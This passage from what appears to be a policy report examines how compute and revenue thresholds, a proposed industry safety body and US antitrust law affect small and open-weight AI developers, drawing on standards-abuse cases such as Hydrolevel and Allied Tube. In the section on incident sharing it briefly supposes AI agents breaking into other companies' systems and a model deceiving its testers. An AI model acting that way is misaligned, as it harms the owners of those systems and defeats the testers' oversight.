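Here N is the number of parameters the model uses to process each token (a word or part of a word), and D is the number of tokens in its training data. Training a model with 100 billion such parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10²⁴ calculations, just below the European threshold. With 1.2 trillion parameters and the same data, it would take about 1.1 × 10²⁶, above both the European and California thresholds.

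A computing threshold spares developers of smaller models from paperwork, but it's a poor measure of danger. Better training methods let developers reach the same capability with fewer calculations, so a model as capable as one that crossed the threshold last year may fall below it this year. If open-weight models trail the leading models by only a few months, an exempt developer could soon release an open-weight model with abilities that a covered company had to report, and nobody could recall it afterwards.

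Revenue thresholds protect new companies from costs they can't afford, but they can also exempt a company that has little revenue and billions of dollars from investors. OpenAI and Anthropic both trained leading models when their sales were small. California partly closes this gap by applying its reporting rules to every developer above the computing threshold, whatever its revenue.

Not all open-weight developers benefit from these exemptions. Xiaomi's phone business takes its revenue far above $500 million, so California would treat it as a large developer if it trained a model above the computing threshold. The European Union excuses open-source developers from some documentation, but not if their models pose a systemic risk. These laws treat size and openness as separate questions, although companies often argue about them as if they were the same.

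### What small and open-weight developers can influence

A developer has influence over a rule if it helps write the rule, can block changes to it, or can refuse to follow it without losing much. The table compares these forms of influence for small and open-weight developers.

| Rules | Part in writing them | Power to block changes | Freedom to stay out |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFA | None known so far | None known | Likely at first, but SAFA could include them later |
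| White House accord | None of the signatories is small | None | Complete, because they didn't sign |
| Paris call | Several signed | No formal power | Complete |
| Dumfries House Principles | Mostly large companies named | No formal power | Complete, because nobody signed |
| EU code of practice | Open to anyone interested | None, since the drafters and officials decide | They can reject the code but must obey the Act |
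| California and New York laws | Lobbying | None | Exemptions below the thresholds |
| Australian plan | Consultation still to come | None | They can stay out of Australia, or may fall below a future threshold |

Small developers have the most say in the least binding agreements. Cohere and Mistral had a place beside OpenAI in the Paris call, but signatories can ignore it with few consequences. SAFA could affect small developers much more, especially if governments later adopted its standards, but they have no confirmed place in it.

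In September, Cohere's chief executive, Aidan Gomez, accused the leading American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. According to The Straits Times, he accepts that AI needs rules but questions who is writing them, which developers can take part and whom the rules benefit. 李 reports similar fears that SAFA could become a barrier to entry, especially for open-source developers. Competition officials have also questioned the leading developers' motives.

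Even sensible rules could keep competitors out, because a fixed testing cost takes a larger share of a small developer's revenue. Testers might also want to test open-weight models for longer, since developers can't withdraw them after release. That caution may be justified, but it would cost open-weight developers more.

SAFA's supporters can reply that its first assessments would cover its founders and leave out many of the developers it supposedly threatens. The founders would take on a burden that some of their competitors could avoid. Hassabis also proposed that the industry provide most of a "substantial" budget, partly to pay for the computing that large tests require. If the founders used that money to test smaller developers' models for free, they would remove most of those developers' disadvantage.

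The most prominent opponents are also large. Meta is one of the world's largest companies, and Nvidia dominates the market for AI chips. A standard they both disliked could still help a start-up, particularly if an accredited audit made customers trust the start-up's models more.

The reply addresses the concern about costs better than the concern about control. A developer left out of the first assessments saves money, but it may also be absent while the founders choose the tests and decide what counts as a frontier model. By the time its models cross the threshold, companies and auditors may have built their work around those choices. In gene synthesis, similarly, the large suppliers' consortium adopted a screening practice that smaller firms supported, but the consortium kept control of every later revision.

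SAFA's membership rules will therefore matter at least as much as its first safety standards. SAFA could give smaller developers votes on the threshold, publish its tests for anyone to use and let an outside panel hear appeals. These changes would cost the founders little compared with what they spend on training, and would let developers appeal their classification to someone other than their competitors.

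## When do joint safety rules become unlawful exclusion?

The companies planning SAFA compete with one another, so American competition (antitrust) law limits what they can agree on. Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that restrain trade. Almost any contract restrains trade a little, so courts apply the rule only to restraints they consider unreasonable.

### What the law bans and what it weighs

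Courts treat some agreements between competitors as illegal per se, condemning them without examining their effects. In *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, Felstead (2025) lists agreements to fix prices, divide up markets or restrict output as examples. Courts judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

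Courts usually judge safety standards under the rule of reason because standards can help competition. A customer who can't judge a new company's product may buy it anyway if it has passed a well-known test. But a standard also lets competitors decide together whose products are acceptable, so courts look closely at how they decided. A standard isn't unlawful merely because some company's product fails it.

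Safety does not generally excuse restrictions on competition. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' society barred its members from competing on price, arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected this defence because the Sherman Act is based on the assumption that competition is beneficial, and only Congress can decide otherwise. A standards body can therefore argue that its tests help buyers choose, but probably not that the public would be safer if companies competed less.

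The Justice Department, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), state attorneys general and private parties can all sue. A private plaintiff that wins normally recovers three times its loss, so a small firm that lost $5 million to a rigged standard could collect $15 million. The threat of a suit gives small firms some power over a standards body even when they have no seat on its committees.

### How a competitor used the boiler code against Hydrolevel

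Heating boilers need a device that cuts off the fuel when the water runs low. McDonnell & Miller had dominated the market for these devices for decades when a small company, Hydrolevel, began selling one with a time delay. In early 1971 Hydrolevel won over an important customer, Brooklyn Union Gas.

John James, a vice president of McDonnell & Miller, was also vice-chairman of the ASME subcommittee that interpreted the relevant part of the boiler code. The subcommittee's chairman was T. R. Hardin, an executive at the boiler insurer Hartford. The two men helped write a letter asking ASME whether a device with a time delay met the code. ASME's staff passed the letter to Hardin, who prepared the answer himself. It suggested such a device might not cut off the fuel in time. McDonnell & Miller's sales staff used the answer to persuade customers that Hydrolevel's product violated the code.

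By the time Hydrolevel found out and complained, James had become the subcommittee's chairman. ASME told Hydrolevel that the code did not forbid time delays, but customers remained wary and the company never recovered.

In *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982), the Supreme Court ruled six to three that ASME was liable, even though the society had gained nothing from the scheme and its leaders had not approved it. James and Hardin had acted with ASME's apparent authority, meaning that outsiders had good reason to think they spoke for it. Most states had made the code law, so an unfavourable interpretation could ruin a manufacturer. The majority thought liability would give ASME a strong reason to prevent such abuse.

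The case suggests that people should not interpret a rule when the answer affects their own employer's competitor. It also shows why a standards body should control informal advice as carefully as the rules themselves. SAFA's staff could do as much damage as a formal vote by telling a start-up's customers that its tests looked inadequate.

### How steel producers packed a vote

Builders run electrical wires through tubes called conduit. The National Electrical Code, which the National Fire Protection Association revises every three years, approved steel conduit. Indian Head made plastic conduit and proposed adding it to the 1981 edition. Plastic was cheaper to install and less likely to cause a short circuit, but steel producers warned that it could give off toxic fumes in a fire. An expert panel accepted the proposal, which then needed a majority vote at the association's annual meeting.

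Allied Tube, the largest American producer of steel conduit, joined other steel companies in recruiting 230 people to attend and vote against plastic conduit. Allied's own recruits included a sales director's wife and employees who had nothing to do with electrical products. Group leaders used walkie-talkies and hand signals to tell the recruits how to vote. The meeting rejected the proposal by 394 votes to 390. If all the recruits voted against it, the other members supported it by 390 to 164.

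The association's board turned down Indian Head's appeal because the steel companies had not broken its rules. When Indian Head sued, Allied argued that it had only been trying to influence governments, many of which adopted the code automatically. American law generally allows competitors to lobby governments together, even for laws that would hurt their rivals.

In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), the Supreme Court held that this protection did not cover the packed vote, because the association was a private body and some of its voting members stood to profit from the outcome. The Court accepted that private standards can benefit competition when they rest on "the merits of objective expert judgments" and fair procedures keep interested members from biasing them. The steel companies could still have presented their evidence about fumes to the panel.

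A standards body therefore needs rules that stop a company from buying extra votes. The decision also means that SAFA's founders can't avoid antitrust law just because they expect governments to adopt its standards later.

### Did car makers agree to delay pollution controls?

In January 1969 the Justice Department sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association. The companies had worked together on pollution controls since the 1950s and shared their patents without charging royalties. The government alleged that they had also agreed not to compete in developing the equipment and to install it only on dates they had chosen together.

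According to the complaint, the car makers could have fitted 1962 models sold nationwide with a device that reduced fumes from the engine's crankcase. Some were willing to, but they all agreed to wait until 1963. The government also alleged that in 1964 they tried to postpone exhaust controls in California until the 1967 models. That June, California approved devices from outside manufacturers, which made exhaust controls compulsory on 1966 models. The car makers then fitted their own systems a year earlier than they had planned.

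The companies denied wrongdoing and settled in October 1969, so no court decided whether the allegations were true. The settlement, *United States v. Automobile Manufacturers Association*, forbade them from agreeing to restrain the development or installation of pollution controls. It also required them to license certain patents free of charge and restricted their joint statements to regulators.

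Sharing research is usually a harmless form of cooperation, but in this case it allegedly helped companies ensure that none of them adopted a better precaution before the others. The obvious safeguard is to let every member adopt such a precaution as soon as it is ready. Outside manufacturers also made it difficult for the car makers to claim that they needed more time, which suggests another way that small firms can shape norms.

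### Which AI arrangements the law protects

The table shows how courts would probably treat different kinds of cooperation between AI developers, judging from these cases. Much depends on the details of each agreement.

| Arrangement | Likely approach | Existing protection | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing incident reports | Rule of reason | Government policy and a federal law on cyber threats | Incidents that aren't cyber threats |
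| Writing common tests | Rule of reason | Federal law on joint research and standards | Companies that misuse the process |
| Refusing to deal with non-members | Depends on the group's power and reasons | Little | Most of the arrangement |
| Agreeing to slow development | Probably illegal per se | None, unless a law requires it | Nearly everything |

In 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC said that companies could normally share technical information about cyber threats without violating antitrust law. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 added a temporary antitrust exemption for such exchanges. The exemption would probably cover a warning that AI agents were breaking into other companies' systems. It might not cover a warning that a model had deceived its testers, although a Mondaq article likens incident reports to cyber warnings. A report carries more antitrust risk if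 it also reveals an unreleased model's price or launch date.

Shared tests carry fairly low antitrust risk if each developer decides for itself what to do with the results. OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's public models in 2025, and Felstead proposes deeper cooperation of this kind. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act requires courts to judge joint research under the rule of reason. If the companies notify the government, a successful plaintiff can recover only its actual loss rather than triple that amount. Congress extended this protection to standards bodies in 2004 but not to the companies that take part in them, so ASME might benefit from it today, but McDonnell & Miller would not.

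Refusing to deal with non-members is legally much riskier. In *Radiant Burners v. Peoples Gas* (1961), a manufacturer alleged that an industry association had unfairly denied its gas burner a seal of approval, and that utilities then refused to supply gas to anyone who used the burner. The Supreme Court held that these allegations, if true, described a per se violation. Later decisions are more lenient towards groups that don't control anything a competitor needs. SAFA's members could probably deny their logo to a developer that failed a fair test. Agreeing not to rent it computing power would be riskier, because that could cut the developer off from something it can't operate without.

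### Can developers agree to slow down?

The answer depends largely on who makes the decision. Felstead discusses a proposal by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett under which all developers would stop certain work whenever one developer's model failed a test for dangerous capabilities. He considers four versions of it:

- Each developer decides for itself whether to stop. This carries little legal risk because the developers have not agreed on anything.
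- The developers sign a contract to stop together. A court could treat this as an illegal agreement to restrict output.
- Each developer makes a separate contract with the same auditor and promises to stop if any developer's model fails. One company's failure would still halt another's work, but an independent auditor and objective tests might persuade a court to apply the rule of reason.
- A law requires them to stop. Obeying it would not violate antitrust law.

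Courts disagree about arrangements that run through a shared intermediary, as in the third version. Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) describes two lawsuits over hotels that gave data to the same pricing software. In July 2026, one federal appeals court revived the case against Atlantic City casinos. A year earlier, the appeals court that covers California had rejected a similar case about Las Vegas hotels. The facts differed somewhat, but an AI developer can't assume that using a shared auditor removes the legal risk.

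The law on joint research offers little help to companies that agree to slow down, because it generally excludes agreements that restrict members' other research. The form of an agreement also matters, according to the law firm Holland & Knight. A court would view a promise to invest jointly in safety research, with each company setting its own timetable, very differently from a promise to slow down together.

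In his September essay, Amodei suggested something between the two. Once a model had a certain dangerous capability, its developer would have to meet agreed safety requirements before going further. This seems easier to defend than a common timetable, because a developer could proceed as soon as it met the requirements. It would still be risky if the companies chose requirements they knew nobody could meet for a year, or agreed to limit the computing power they used for training.

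Four subscribers to AI services filed a proposed class action in California on 18 September against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (also known as xAI), according to Huamani (2026), *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*. The plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down on its own, but they object to an alleged agreement that they say took shape mainly on 12 September, when Amodei published his essay and executives of the other three companies publicly supported it. They argue that competitors may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous" (quoted in CBS News, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*).

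The plaintiffs will have to show that these public statements amounted to an agreement, not just similar opinions, and that the agreement harmed them. Legal 500 reports that a judge recently dismissed consumers' claims that Google's search agreements had held back innovation, because the consumers had no evidence that better search engines would otherwise have been available. Subscribers who say they would otherwise have had better AI models may face the same problem.

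The case was still at an early stage in November. Mathur-Ashton (2026) reported in *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action* that the judge had refused to separate SpaceXAI from the other defendants, a ruling that doesn't decide whether anyone broke the law.

### The dispute over an exemption

AI developers have wanted clearer rules for some time. In 2024, Anthropic asked the US government for guidance on which kinds of safety cooperation the law allows. In his September 2026 essay, Amodei asked for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had already secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence policy bill earlier in the year, while Congress was still negotiating the bill.

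Officials were sceptical. FTC chair Andrew Ferguson said on 15 September, "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging". He meant that the companies might want rules that raise their rivals' costs. An exemption could also stop those rivals from suing.

Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, was more welcoming. Two days later he said any frontier developer with a concern could have a meeting, but none had asked for one, according to Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*. He was also considering updating the 2014 cybersecurity policy for AI. By October, Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reported that AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would let them slow development together. Amodei had publicly requested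 much less.

Altman had already said that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, argued that the law doesn't prohibit legitimate safety cooperation. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, also thinks companies have more room to cooperate than the debate suggests. Hanley and Rao (2026) went further in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, calling the request for an exemption "a ruse".

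In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) published the views of unnamed antitrust experts. Most opposed an exemption, but many wanted the government to explain what the law permits. One worried that officials would otherwise start weighing lost competition against safety, which *Professional Engineers* arguably forbids. Another pointed out that industries have long used safety to justify anticompetitive standards.

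The critics are right that developers can share warnings and write tests under existing law, but they are less convincing when they suggest that the law is clear enough for everything safety might require. If several companies needed to stop training at the same time, they couldn't safely agree to do so without a new law. Official guidance wouldn't solve this problem, because it only indicates whom the government is likely to sue and doesn't prevent private lawsuits. A court may find the guidance persuasive but can still rule against a company that followed it.

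An exemption for a slowdown would carry a different risk. If it covered everything a safety body did, it could protect a company that used the body to shut out a competitor, as McDonnell & Miller did, along with one trying to prevent a disaster. Congress could reduce this risk by limiting the exemption to a specific emergency and a fixed period, and by letting excluded firms still sue over rigged tests and refusals to deal.

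The government does not seem to have issued guidance on these questions by early December 2026. It withdrew its general guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024. Officials were working on a replacement in July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026), but they don't appear to have finished it. The Justice Department published a memo on 3 December about how companies should use AI, which *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI* (Smalley, 2026) describes as a reminder to follow existing laws and maintain strong internal controls.

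Developers also can't treat the White House accord as permission. It commits companies to meet regularly and set safety standards, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). But in a 1940 price-fixing case, the Supreme Court held that officials could not make an unlawful agreement legal simply by knowing about it and approving it.

### Keeping a safety body open to small firms

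The 2004 law on standards bodies protects only those whose procedures provide openness, a balance of interests, fair process, appeals and consensus. SAFA would therefore have a legal as well as a practical reason to treat small firms fairly.

Voting rules matter most where companies have the most money at stake. Under a common American test of balance, no single interest group should hold more than a third of the seats on a committee that writes safety standards. A committee of twelve might have four members from the largest developers, four from smaller and open-weight developers, and four from outside the industry. If a rule needed eight votes, no group could pass or block it alone. Each company would have to be limited to one vote, however many subsidiaries it owned, or it could repeat Allied Tube's tactic.

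The outside members could come from universities, customers, insurers and groups that represent the public. They should not depend on the largest developers for their income. The body would probably have to pay them, because otherwise only people with wealthy employers could afford to do the work.

The body should publish its reasons for every rule, interpretation and refusal to accredit someone, and disclose any conflicts of interest. A small developer could then challenge the evidence instead of guessing why it had failed. Some details of a test for biological-weapons risks would have to stay secret, but independent reviewers could examine them.

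Appeals should go to people who had no part in the original decision, unlike Hydrolevel's complaint, which went back to the subcommittee James then chaired. Appeals also need a deadline, because a start-up with enough money for six months gains little from winning after a year.

Membership fees should depend on revenue. Suppose a body costs $20 million a year and has 20 members with combined revenue of $150 billion. Equal fees would be $1 million each, which is 10 percent of revenue for a start-up with revenue of $10 million. If fees were proportional to revenue, the start-up would pay about $1,300 and a developer with revenue of $65 billion would pay about $8.7 million. The large developer might expect more influence in return, so the body's rules should not tie votes to fees.
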